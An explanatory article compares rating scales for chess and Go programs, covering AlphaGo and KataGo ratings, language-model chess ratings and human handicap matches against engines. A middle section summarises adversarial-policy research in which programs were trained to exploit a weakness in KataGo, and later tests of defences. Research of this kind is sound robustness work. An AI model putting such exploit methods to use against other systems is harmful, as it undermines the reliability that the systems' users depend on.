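Stockfish and Reckless each appear under several accounts with very different ratings, presumably because the index limits their strength. The rule works well at the highest ratings but is off by 242 points for Zeppelin and 541 for the random mover. Individual results are also noisy. Two Reckless accounts whose engine ratings differ by 214 points have almost the same Lichess rating in bullet, the fastest form of play. The index's developers advise caution and have not adopted the rule. Their project also can't separate human opponents from the general Lichess environment, where bots can play one another.

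The choice of conversion factor matters most for engines far above human level. Suppose an engine list and a human scale agree at 2800. An engine listed at 3792 would then convert to 3544 with Kaufman's factor and 3344 with the slope of the Lichess rule. Neither figure is a FIDE rating, because no one has measured the slope between 2900 and 3800 with FIDE-rated opponents.

Among the weakest engines, the discrepancy runs in the other direction, as Tomic expected. In *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating* (lkaufman, 2022), Kaufman reported an engine called Safrad with a CCRL blitz rating of 1009 and a claimed Lichess rating of 2050, though he doubted that the difference could be real. A conversion that only adds a constant would have to add about 1,000 points for Safrad and subtract hundreds for Stockfish.

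Describing an engine by a human title needs the same caution. In *Giraffe*, Lai (2015) placed his engine at about the level of a FIDE International Master. The engine had played thousands of games against people on the Internet Chess Club, including a grandmaster and several International Masters, and Banks had tested it against other programs. Neither set of games was played in FIDE's pool, so the title describes an approximate strength.

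### The scale of the AlphaGo papers

DeepMind's published ratings for AlphaGo show how far a Go scale can extend beyond the human games it includes. The first paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), anchored the scale to Fan Hui, the European champion, at 2,908. Fan was a professional, but far from the strongest. A gap of 230 points, roughly one amateur dan rank on the server KGS, gave the higher-rated player a 79% chance of winning.

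The second paper, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), gave ratings for four versions. It calculated them from games among the versions at five seconds per move and from the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional who had won many world titles. It included the human matches because play among the versions alone would have made the ratings unrealistically high.

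| Version | Rating | Gap to the version above | Results against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | – | 5–0 and 3–2 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 595 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 1,119 | 60–0 online, 3–0 against Ke Jie |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 327 | None published |

The lowest rating is well supported. AlphaGo Fan won eight of its ten games against Fan Hui, which corresponds to a rating gap of 241 points, and its rating is 236 points above his. Five of the games, which it won 3–2, were informal and played at a faster speed, so the agreement may be partly luck.

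Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo gives a much less precise estimate. AlphaGo's four wins in five games also correspond to a 241-point lead, but a player with any winning chance between 28% and 99.5% could plausibly produce that score. The program may therefore have been anywhere from 161 points weaker than Lee to more than 900 points stronger. Games among AlphaGo versions narrow the estimate, but only by comparing closely related programs.

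Master's 60 online wins against leading professionals set a lower limit on its rating lead over them. A player with less than a 95.1% chance of winning each game would win all 60 less than one time in 20. At the fast time controls used, Master was therefore probably at least 516 Elo points ahead of its average opponent. The results don't establish whether the lead was 600 points or 1,200, since a player with either lead would usually win nearly every game.

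AlphaGo Zero's rating depends entirely on results against other programs. In a separate match with two hours per player, it beat Master 89–11, which corresponds to a lead of 363 points, close to the 327-point gap on the scale. It also beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. By the reasoning above, that result alone supports a lead of at least 607 points, while the gap on the scale is 1,446. Most of the difference comes from adding up gaps between versions.

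Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, used Zero's 89–11 result against Master, the version that beat Ke Jie in May 2017, to compare Zero with people. If Master would have won more than 11% of a long series against Ke Jie, Zero should beat him more than half the time. The calculation multiplies Master's odds against Ke Jie by Zero's odds against Master, which were about 8 to 1, so odds of 1 to 8 become even. This relies much less on the rating scale than the claim that Zero leads the best human by 1,500 points, and Master's results make the starting assumption easy to accept. It still assumes that strength against Master carries over to people.

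The same steps give a cautious estimate of about 880 points for Zero's lead over strong professionals, since Master leads them by at least 516 points and Zero leads Master by 363. The true lead may well be larger, but the other 600 or so points in the usual figure come from games between programs.

### KataGo and the Go servers

KataGo's ratings come from games between its own versions, and the scale starts near zero with an untrained network that plays almost at random. A rating of 13,227 is therefore more than four times the human range of 2,987 points estimated earlier for Go. Some of those points lie below the weakest human beginner and some above the best professional, but games between networks don't show where on the scale either player would be.

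KataGo's developers need a scale that shows whether a new network is better than the last, and they don't need to know the human level for that. The opponents they use are varied but all come from the same training project, so they may share weaknesses that no rating game reveals.

On the Computer Go Server (CGOS), programs play only one another. Its full-board scale has long used GNU Go, an old free program, as an anchor with a rating fixed at 1800. The Go servers KGS and OGS let programs play rated games against people, so a program can earn a rank in a human pool. This works well for programs of amateur strength, but KGS ranks stop at 9 dan, so a top amateur and a program far beyond any human can have the same rank.

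### When no single number fits

A stretched scale still puts players in the right order, but when results are intransitive, there may be no right order. Suppose A scores 70% against B, B scores 70% against C, and C scores 70% against A. A 70% score corresponds to a lead of 147 points. But if A is 147 points above B and B is 147 above C, then C must be 294 below A, whereas C's score against A implies that C is 147 above. If each pair plays the same number of games, the best fit gives all three players the same rating, so it predicts 50% for every pairing and is wrong by 20 percentage points each time.

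KataGo provides a far larger example. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat it. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo when it was playing at a strength well above any human's. A score of 97% corresponds to a lead of about 604 Elo points. Yet the programs otherwise played Go badly and lost to ordinary amateurs.

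The amateur beats the specialist, the specialist beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur, so the specialist's rating on a single scale depends on its mix of opponents. It would rank above every professional if it played only KataGo, but below the regulars at a Go club if it played only people there. Each rating would accurately summarize the games behind it but be useless for predicting results against the other opponents.

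One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the specialist's way of exploiting this weakness and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. Nothing in a rating based on millions of games between KataGo's versions had indicated that this was possible.

Later attempts to remove the weakness had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and then trained new opponents against each.

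| Defence | Win rate of the newly trained opponent |
|---|---|
| KataGo trained on positions chosen to expose the weakness | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new specialists | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defended programs resisted the earlier specialists well, so testing them only against known opponents would have given too favourable a result. The 91% and 81% in the table don't form a rating scale, because each score comes from a different opponent, trained to beat the program it played.

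KataGo's ordinary rating still predicts its results against other strong programs, and a professional who simply tries to play good moves should expect to lose to it. But the rating measures performance against the kinds of opponents in the pool, which don't include someone searching for the program's worst case.

### Chess ratings of language models

Language models that play chess by continuing the written record of a game usually get their ratings from games against a weakened Stockfish, which has skill levels from 0 to 20. Researchers have a model play a few hundred games against one or more levels, then calculate its rating from its score and the ratings assigned to those levels.

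*Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) rates Stockfish at about 1,320 on level 0, 1,468 on level 1, 2,204 on level 5 and at least 3,200 on level 20. The paper calls these values rough anchors because they depend on Stockfish's version, the hardware, the time control and the memory setting. The values come from games between Stockfish's own levels, and Stockfish's documentation ties its strength settings to a CCRL list. A model's rating obtained this way may therefore be linked to human ratings through a Stockfish level, an engine list, the Swedish list and 115 games from the last century or so.

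The weakened engine also makes mistakes that people usually don't. Lowering Stockfish's skill level makes it choose inferior moves at random more often, but doesn't reduce how far it looks ahead. At level 0, it can calculate a long combination and then give away a piece, whereas a person rated 1,320 overlooks the combination. A model that scores 50% against level 0 might therefore score higher or lower against that person.

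Frisoni and colleagues combined five small language models, each trained to imitate a different grandmaster. The researchers limited Stockfish 16.1 to 100,000 positions per move instead of giving it a clock. This removes differences between computers, but the official ratings are based on a different setting. The last column of the table adds the rating lead implied by each score to level 0's rating of 1,320.

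| System | Score against level 0 | Implied lead | Implied rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before grandmaster training | 54.1% | 29 | 1,349 |
| Mixture of Masters | 69.7% | 145 | 1,465 |
| Mixture of Masters, illegal moves blocked | 78.1% | 221 | 1,541 |

The last two rows differ by 76 points because only one of them blocks illegal moves. Normally, the model loses a game as soon as it produces an illegal move. Blocking such moves raises its score without teaching it anything about chess. Other tests use rules between these two, such as Kaggle's Game Arena, a public contest between AI models, which allows three further attempts after an illegal move.

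Games also stop after 90 moves by each side, and Stockfish's evaluation of the final position then decides the result. A model can therefore get credit for a winning position it might not have been able to finish. For their main ratings, Frisoni and colleagues used 600 games, 100 against each level from 0 to 5. This reduces the dependence on level 0 but doesn't remove errors that all the levels share.

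Earlier results used other methods, as the survey in the same paper shows.

| Model | Year | Rating | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen's small language model | 2024 | About 1,300 | Stockfish levels 0 to 5, 1,000 games each |
| Ruoss and colleagues' model | 2024 | 2,895 | People on Lichess, about 150 blitz games |
| Zhang and colleagues' model | 2025 | 1,788 | Stockfish levels 0 to 2, 100 games each |

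The table's ratings of 2,895, 1,788 and, from 2026, 1,465 are not comparable, so the drop from 2,895 to 1,788 in a year does not show that programs got weaker. The 2,895 comes from Lichess's blitz pool. Ruoss and colleagues also trained their model on Stockfish's evaluations of moves, while Karvonen's learned only from game records. Five of the 13 papers surveyed estimated a rating, and no two of them used the same combination of rating system, opponents and number of games.

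Frisoni and colleagues regard games against people as the best standard because they place a model directly in a human pool. Such games take a long time to collect, and the people who challenge an unknown bot may not resemble other players. Even so, 150 games against people measure a model's human level better than several thousand against one weakened engine, because additional engine games reduce the statistical error but not the uncertainty in the anchor.

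## Measuring the gap above humans with handicaps

The strongest programs beat people in almost every game played without a handicap, so those games can't show how large the programs' lead is. Testers instead look for the handicap at which the human scores half the points, then convert it into Elo if they can. Recent matches suggest that the world's strongest Go player needs about two stones when he has hours to think, and that a strong chess grandmaster needs about a knight. Converting these handicaps into Elo is much less reliable, because the value of a stone or a knight at this level is extrapolated.

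Measuring the gap also takes fewer games when the contest is close. If two opponents are evenly matched, 20 games without draws usually give an estimate within about 150 Elo points of the true gap. If the favourite wins 99% of the time, the same precision takes about 500 games.

### Professionals against Go programs

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) calls his 2–1 victory the first official series win by a human over KataGo under these conditions.

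| Date | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned |
| 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points |

Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo ran on a machine with four RTX 3090 graphics cards and had to move within 20 seconds, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*.

Three games are too few to establish that two stones is the fair handicap, because a player with anywhere from a 9% to a 99% chance of winning each game could plausibly win two of the three. Shin said he still couldn't claim to beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

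Judging by his practice games, his fair handicap was probably between two and three stones before he began preparing for the match, and closer to two by the time he played it. Before the match, he said in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’* that until he received the invitation he had never lost with three stones and never won with two. Once he started preparing, he began to win with two as well.

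Other professionals need more stones. Many lost to KataGo with three, and some lost with four, according to Kim (2026) in *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리*. FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, was already giving professionals two stones in January 2018. It beat Ke Jie and won 30 of 34 such games, according to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones*. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed in *Go lives*, says FineArt usually wins about 90% of games when it gives two stones. These are casual games at one minute per move, so they don't show how the same professionals would do with five hours.

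A test on 14 April 2026 used an even faster clock, giving professionals five minutes each plus three periods of 30 seconds. The program was GreenSpot, a trial version of the Go program BlueSpot, running on a single graphics processor. The organizers adjusted the handicap from game to game. *Code Name* (xela, 2026) counted seven games. The human lost on time with three stones, won with four, won one of three games with five, and won both games with six.

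The professionals did better with four stones than with five, so chance or the choice of players must have affected the results. In the forum thread *Anyone else looking forward to this?*, one user found kyu-level or low-dan mistakes in one of the five-stone losses and suspected that a technical problem caused the loss on time.

### Turning stones into Elo

A two-stone handicap gives Black less than two extra moves, because Black would normally move first anyway, giving White about seven points of komi in return. In the Shin match, Black gave only half a point. The handicap was therefore one full extra move plus the half move that komi usually cancels, or about 1.5 stones. KataGo's estimate of its value was 18.5 points. At Morse's figure of about 14 points per stone, 1.5 stones would be worth 21, so even the conversion from stones to points is approximate.

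To convert 1.5 stones into Elo, we need to know how often the stronger of two players that far apart wins an even game. At the level of Shin and KataGo, the stronger side would win nearly every time, which is why a handicap is used. The available values for converting stones to Elo come from weaker players, small changes in komi or a program's own estimates.

| Basis for the value of a stone | Elo value of 1.5 stones |
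|---|---|
| DeepMind talk: a player one stone stronger wins 75% | 286 |
| First AlphaGo paper: 230 Elo per stone | 345 |
| Komi statistics: 302 Elo per stone | 453 |
| EGF formula, starting from 2940 GoR | 655 |
| Program's estimate that Shin had a 99% chance at the start | 798 |
| EGF formula, starting from 3050 GoR | 1,114 |

In *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, Labelle collected the values behind the first three rows. The 99% in the fifth row is a rounded evaluation that assumes both sides play about as well as the program. If the true chance were 99.5%, the value would rise from 798 points to 920.

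The lowest figure, a lead of 286 points, looks too small because it would give Shin about one win in six games without a handicap, whereas AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. Some players in *Anyone else looking forward to this?* consider today's best programs at least two stones stronger than AlphaGo. But human players have also improved. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on Shin's match, thought that without ten years of learning from AI, even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult.

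The EGF formula gives the highest value because the world's leading player, at an estimated 3050 GoR, is so close to the formula's ceiling of 3300. A three-stone handicap is worth 2.5 stones, so it would add 250 points. That would reach the ceiling exactly, and the formula would give KataGo an infinite lead.

Games between programs can be used to measure how much Elo a handicap stone is worth, but the programs in the available tests were much weaker than KataGo. In its first AlphaGo paper, DeepMind rated the older programs CrazyStone, Zen and Pachi with and without four handicap stones. Labelle divided the rating differences by three, because Black had also given White komi, and got 153 Elo per stone for players of 2 to 6 dan on the server KGS and about 187 for those of 6 to 10 dan. The value was still rising at the top of that range, so a fixed value taken from amateurs is likely to understate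 KataGo's lead.

The winning margin doesn't solve the problem either. In the third game, Shin started 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, so he gave up only seven points, about the normal komi. Taken literally, this suggests that he could have played a close game as Black with no handicap stones and no komi. Morse called that idea absurd. A player who is far ahead can give up points to keep the position simple, as Shin did, but in an even game he would have had no lead to protect. In the second game, he also followed a memorized opening sequence that, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, settled a quarter of the board.

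### Leela's odds matches

In chess, the stronger side gives odds by starting without a piece or pawn. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero has special versions for different odds, and these had played more than a million games on Lichess by December 2025. The table gives results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and from two forum threads. Where a match used several time controls, the three-minute games have their own row.

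| Human side | Odds | Human's time per game | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 4.5 of 6 |
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | Other fast controls | 2.5 of 4 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 2 of 10 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Other fast controls | 2.5 of 4 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | 4 of the first 7 |
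| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | Blitz | 2 of 16 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 4.5 of 14 |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50, from February 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 14.5 of 59 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 9 of 31 |

Liang was rated 2687, according to *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. He didn't win any of his ten three-minute games but was unbeaten in the other four. Benjamin was rated lower, at 2473, but did better with an hour on his clock. He was certain of at least half the points because he led 4–3 with one game left, according to an update from Larry Kaufman quoted by Blass (2025) in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

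The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reported that Nakamura was ranked second in the world when he lost the knight-odds match 14–2. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman wrote that Nakamura had drawn an earlier match at queen odds in bullet chess, and that he expected an extra rook to help him more than it did.

The rook-odds games show the effect of thinking time most clearly. Playing without a rook, Leela had a performance rating (the rating at which the formula would predict its actual score) of 2909 against the top grandmasters in blitz, but only 2321 in Jerusalem. Leela played at blitz speed in Jerusalem too, so most of the nearly 600-point difference probably comes from the humans' extra thinking time.

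Some of it may come from the choice of opponents. Twelve of the 17 players in Jerusalem were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings. Leela also performed at 2417 against the titled players there, about 100 points above its result for the whole field. The program treats every opponent as strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it accepts early draws that it could often avoid against weaker players.

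From these games, Leela Chess Zero estimates that a human would need a rating of about 2400 for a fair match at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds, with a time control of 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. The knight-odds estimate has less support, because only two of the Jerusalem games were at those odds and Benjamin had scored even or better while rated 2473, though his rating had once reached 2620.

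### Why a knight has no fixed Elo value

Like a stone in Go, an extra knight decides more games between strong players, who rarely lose a piece by accident. Labelle fitted a curve to the few available results of games at odds:

Elo per pawn = 26.59 × e^(R/1020)

where R is the players' rating. It gives 116 Elo points per pawn at 1500, 230 at 2200 and 340 at 2600. Leela Chess Zero estimates a knight at three pawns and a rook at about four, counted from the starting position. By these figures, a knight is worth about 350 Elo points at 1500 and 1,020 at 2600.

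More thinking time also makes a handicap worth more Elo, because players make fewer mistakes and keep the extra material more often. A value measured in blitz therefore can't be used for slow games.

Leela breaks even with a 2600-rated player at knight odds, and we can use this to estimate its strength without a handicap. The project's own estimates for knight odds and rook odds differ by 200 rating points, and the two pieces differ in value by one pawn. At 200 points per pawn, a knight is worth 600 points, which would put Leela at 3200. Using Labelle's value per pawn for 2600-rated players instead gives about 3620.

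But a pawn should be worth more rating points as the rating rises. If we apply Labelle's curve continuously, the first pawn raises the rating from 2600 to about 3010, the second raises it to about 3720, and the third would raise it without limit. Labelle fitted the curve to much weaker players, and it stops giving sensible values at ratings far below those of the engines.

### Specialists at giving handicaps

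An extra move in Go and an extra knight in chess have no common unit, so we can't compare KataGo's two-stone handicap with Leela's knight handicap to see which program is further ahead of humans. Even within one game, a handicap measures how well a program catches up against a weaker opponent, a skill that training can improve separately from its strength in even games.

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, but they faced different versions of Leela. Navara played an ordinary network with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine avoid simplifying into a draw. Liang played a network trained for odds games. In the three-minute games, Navara scored 75% and Liang 20%, a difference of about 430 Elo points. Sixteen games leave a wide margin of error, but the Leela Chess Zero project also reports a large improvement from the new network.

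KataGo has a handicap mode too. Its developers trained it on games between copies with different amounts of search. The copy with more search learned to play aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would probably answer badly. Morse believes that the organizers lowered the setting for this mode in Shin's match, and has said that they might raise it next year while keeping the handicap at two stones. If Shin then lost, it wouldn't necessarily mean that KataGo's lead in even games had grown.

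GreenSpot may have been the opposite kind. One user in *Anyone else looking forward to this?* thought its developers had trained it to beat people with trick moves, and that professionals used to high handicaps would know how to answer those moves.

People can also prepare for a particular program. According to computer-go.info, which keeps a long list of games between people and Go programs, practice against the same program can improve a person's results by nine stones or more. In the most extreme recent case, Kellin Pelrine, the amateur who learned to exploit KataGo's weakness, beat a KataGo-based bot after giving it nine stones, as *Human games* describes. Morse said Shin did not use this weakness, and that KataGo's developers have since trained the program on the positions that exposed it.

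### How far above today's programs perfect play could be

A perfect Go player might be able to give KataGo only a small handicap. Morse thinks KataGo is within one stone of perfect play and would be surprised if a perfect player gained more than about seven points against it in a game. He bases this on games between top programs, which barely beat one another, but those games wouldn't reveal weaknesses the programs share.

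There are older estimates of how far top professionals are from perfect play. Labelle cites a common view that God would be three ranks above them, or around 13 dan. A user in *Code Name* recalled that Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the last century, said he would be unsure of beating God with two stones, fairly sure with three and ready to bet his life with four. If Shin is about 1.5 stones behind KataGo and KataGo is at most one stone from perfect play, Shin is at most about 2.5 stones from it. That fits the older guesses, though only for games with hours of thinking time.

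A small gap in handicap stones can still be an enormous gap in Elo. Because komi prevents ties, one colour must win under perfect play. A perfect player always wins with that colour, and wins with the other whenever the opponent makes a mistake that changes the result. An opponent who always makes such a mistake loses every game, and no finite rating gap fits that score. The rules of Go therefore set no fixed limit on a perfect player's Elo rating.

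Chess probably does have a limit. Most experts believe that it is a draw with perfect play, though no one has proved it. In that case, even a perfect player can win only when the opponent makes a losing mistake. If an engine loses a share q of its games against perfect play and draws the rest, the perfect player's lead is

400 × log₁₀((1 + q) / (1 − q))

| Share of games the engine loses | Perfect player's lead |
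|---|---|
| 10% | 35 |
| 50% | 191 |
| 90% | 511 |

Stockfish is rated 3792 on CCRL's blitz list. If it lost half its games to a perfect player and drew the rest, that player's rating would be about 3983. Nobody has a perfect player to test it against, so the share of games it would actually lose is unknown.

In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026) puts the rating ceiling at around 4000 because he expects that players of that strength could always draw against an equal opponent. He discussed the idea with ChatGPT but did not calculate the number. CCRL lists ratings above 4000, but these don't contradict his estimate because they come from games with shuffled starting positions, some of which may be much less balanced than the normal one. So a ceiling is meaningful only for a specific rating list and starting position.

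A reader of Friedel's article, jbuczyna, described an estimate made around 2010 by extrapolating the rise in draws between engines as their ratings and thinking times increased. The result was about 3800, which jbuczyna later revised to nearer 3700. Stockfish's rating of 3792 doesn't disprove the lower figure, because the rating scale may have shifted since 2010.

Two perfect chess players could have different ratings against the same engines. Many positions have several moves that preserve the draw, and some of these are harder for the opponent to answer than others. A player who always chose the quietest of them would never lose but would win less often than one who set traps.

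## Comparing how far chess and Go programs have come

In Elo points, AlphaGo Zero's published lead over the best human is more than twice that of the best chess engines. The difference is smaller in some other units, and a more cautious estimate of AlphaGo Zero's strength can make the chess engines' lead the larger one. Any comparison of how far the programs have come should therefore state the unit used.

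### Six units and what they assume

| Unit | What it treats as equal in both games |
|---|---|
| Elo points | The meaning of a given expected score |
| Share of the human span | The two kinds of beginner |
| Standard deviations of human players | The mix of players in the two pools |
| Percentile | The mix of players in the two pools |
| Years of human learning | Starting age, teaching and hours of study |
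| Computing per point gained | How well programs turn computing into strength |

The same Elo lead in chess and Go means the same expected score, but it doesn't mean the same progress, because draws shrink a lead in chess and longer games may widen one in Go.

Dividing a program's lead by the human span removes part of this problem. If some feature of a game makes every rating gap 50% larger, the lead and the span both grow by 50%, so their ratio stays the same. But we then have to choose which beginner marks the bottom of the span.

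Standard deviations avoid that choice but depend on who plays. Percentiles also depend on who plays, and they can't show how far a program has surpassed the best human. Such a program ranks above 100% of people whether it leads by 50 Elo points or 1,500.

### Go ranks beside chess ratings

The units do not match even when we compare only people. In the forum thread *Comparison of go rank with chess rating*, a user called Sharptack matched Go ranks to chess ratings in two ways, one of which was by age. For each age, Sharptack averaged the ratings of several top grandmasters and the ranks of several leading European Go players. At 12, the chess players averaged 2175 and the Go players 1 kyu.

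The other way matched Go ranks to chess ratings by percentile, using data from the Go server OGS and from US Chess. A player stronger than 92% of the pool was ranked 2 kyu in Go or rated 1800 in chess, and one stronger than 96% was ranked 1 dan or rated 2000. De Vos added a third table based on each level's prestige among players. Where a table skips a rank, the comparison below gives the ratings of the nearest ranks on either side.

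| Go rank | Chess rating by age | By percentile | By prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kyu | 1600 | 1200 | 1300 |
| 5 kyu | 1850 | 1600 | 1500–1700 |
| 1 kyu | 2175 | 1800–2000 | 1700–1900 |
| 3 dan | 2425 | 2200 | 2100 |

A 1 kyu could thus be equivalent to a chess master or an ordinary strong club player. The age column is the highest partly because Sharptack compared grandmasters who were among the best in the world with European Go players who were, by Sharptack's own account, average professionals or weaker. The percentile column depends on which pool of chess players is used. Sharptack first tried Chess.com, where the average rating was about 800. The average OGS rank was 9 kyu, so matching the averages puts 9 kyu at 800, but the US Chess figures put it near 1300.

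The columns agree more closely on the rating gaps between ranks than on the ratings themselves. From 10 kyu to 3 dan, they rise by 825, 1,000 and 800 points, and the European Go Federation's formula gives a gap of 959 Elo points between the same ranks in Go.

Sharptack's figures by age also show why a year of learning is a poor unit. The chess players gained 500 points between the ages of eight and nine but only 75 between 17 and 18. A lead of 665 points would equal about 1.3 years of learning at the first rate and almost nine at the second. The Go players' average stayed at 6 dan from 19 to 22, and at that rate no number of years would equal a lead.

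Another user, kvasir, objected that such tables have no defined meaning, since it is unclear what placing a Go player above a chess player means. Kvasir wanted a purpose and a method first, because we can compare apples with oranges by weight but not by which is more of a fruit. De Vos replied that each table used a method based on age, position in the community or prestige. He accepted that none was very accurate, but didn't think this made all comparison impossible, and he considered curiosity a good enough reason to try.

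The reply works for each table separately, because a claim such as "the same share of players is weaker" can be checked. But the objection still applies to a statement that 1 kyu equals 1900 if it doesn't name the method used. The three methods measure different things, so there is no reason to average their results.

A user called Ferran suggested finding a Go network that plays at a given human rank, training a chess network of the same design, and treating the chess network's rating as the equivalent of that rank. This would replace human learning with machine learning as the basis for comparison. It assumes that the design suits both games equally well, and it requires deciding what counts as the same amount of training.

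### The lead over the best human

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares the chess program Stockfish 13, rated 3547 in July 2021, with Carlsen's record of 2882, a lead of 665 points. Carlsen set that record in 2014, and no human had a higher rating in 2021, so the program's lead over the best player of that year was at least as large on these scales.

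In Go, AlphaGo Zero's published rating of 5,185 is about 1,485 points above Ke Jie's rating of about 3,700. Thompson and colleagues instead compare a rating of 5,135 for AlphaGo Zero with Shin Jin-seo's 3,800, a difference of 1,335 points. Ke Jie is the better choice for measuring the program's lead over the best human of its time, because Shin became the top player after AlphaGo Zero had stopped playing.

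The spans below use the same low and middle floors as the earlier table: 100 and 800 in chess, and 30 and 20 kyu in Go. The high floor in chess is FIDE's 1400. Its rough match in Go is 10 kyu, since players at that level are also past the beginner stage. The European formula puts a 10-kyu player 2,201 Elo points below a 9-dan professional.

The last column replaces AlphaGo Zero's published lead with the earlier cautious estimate of 880 points.

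| Chess floor and Go floor | Chess lead as share of span | Go lead, published | Go lead, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 30 kyu | 24% | 50% | 29% |
| 800 and 20 kyu | 32% | 56% | 33% |
| 1400 and 10 kyu | 45% | 67% | 40% |

If the best human is rated 2940 GoR, the published figure, every Go share in the table is higher than every chess share. But if the best human is rated 3050 GoR, Go's share in the first row falls to 43%, just below the highest chess share.

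With the cautious estimate, Go is ahead in the first row, level in the second and behind in the third. But that column treats the two games unequally, because games between programs may have stretched the chess scale too. Applying Kaufman's factor of 0.75 above a rating of 2800 reduces the chess lead to 478 points. Applying the same factor to the part of the Go estimate that comes from games between programs leaves about 790 points. Go is then ahead again in all three rows, by 26% to 17%, 30% to 23% and 36% to 32%.

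Measuring the leads in standard deviations gives a similar result. With the spreads that Duersch and colleagues found, the chess lead is 3.9 standard deviations, the published Go lead is 5.3, and the cautious Go lead is 3.2. With the wider spread that Ben-Moshe and Genesove found among FIDE players, the chess lead falls to 2.5.

Both programs are stronger than any human under every choice, and in every row the gap between champion and program is smaller than the gap between beginner and champion. AlphaGo Zero's lead was probably larger than the chess engines'. The claim that it was twice as large is true in points and in the first row of the table, but false almost everywhere else.

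Today's programs are harder to compare. Stockfish is rated 3792 on the CCRL blitz list, 910 points above Carlsen's record. KataGo has no rating on a comparable scale, and conversions of Shin's two-stone handicap to Elo range from 286 to 1,114 points, so they don't show whether Stockfish or KataGo has the larger lead over the best humans.

### How long programs took to cross the human range

Calendar time is another measure of progress. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, takes the human range to run from a beginner at 800 to Carlsen's 2882. It reports that a program by Alex Bernstein played at about 800 in 1957 and that Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list in 2006. Programs took about 49 years to cross the range, gaining an average of 42 points a year.

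The starting point of 800 has little support. It comes from a graph in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find his source. A graph by L. Stephen Coles shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, several years before Bernstein's program, which AI Impacts considers the first that could play a complete game.

The end of the crossing is also uncertain. Rybka's rating was 51 points above Kasparov's record of 2851, and some past corrections to the Swedish list were larger than that. *Historic trends in chess AI*, another page from AI Impacts, dates superhuman chess to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov. That would shorten the crossing to 40 years. The 2020 account rejects this date because winning one match does not prove a higher rating. Its summary also mistakenly gives 11 years of progress beyond the human level, while its dates give 14.

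Grace estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the human range, from some time before 1987 until 2017. Early programs rarely played in human tournaments, so the date they reached beginner strength is based on informed guesses by the programmer David Fotland and the wiki Sensei's Library. If the first Go program, from 1968, already played like a beginner, the crossing took 49 years, the same as in chess. The estimates therefore don't show that Go programs crossed the human range faster than chess programs.

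Comparing the programs by year also leaves out how much computing power they had. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. That figure comes from 75 times as many processors, each 100 times as powerful, and the number of processors in AlphaGo is a guess. But a difference this large helps explain why Go programs reached the top two decades after chess programs.

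Measured from these end dates, chess programs have been above the human range for 20 years and Go programs for nine. Chess engines are still improving. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, is up to 46 Elo points stronger than version 17, according to its release notes.

### Points a year and stones a year

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs about one stone a year over three decades.

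The chess figure uses the ratings of the yearly leaders of the Swedish list, which rose steadily from 1985 to 2007. Part of the Go evidence comes from the Ing challenge, in which the winner of a computer tournament played strong young trainees at a large handicap. Programs cut the record handicap from 17 stones to 13 in one year, then made no progress for another three. The program Zen improved more steadily on the KGS server, gaining about one dan a year between 2009 and 2013.

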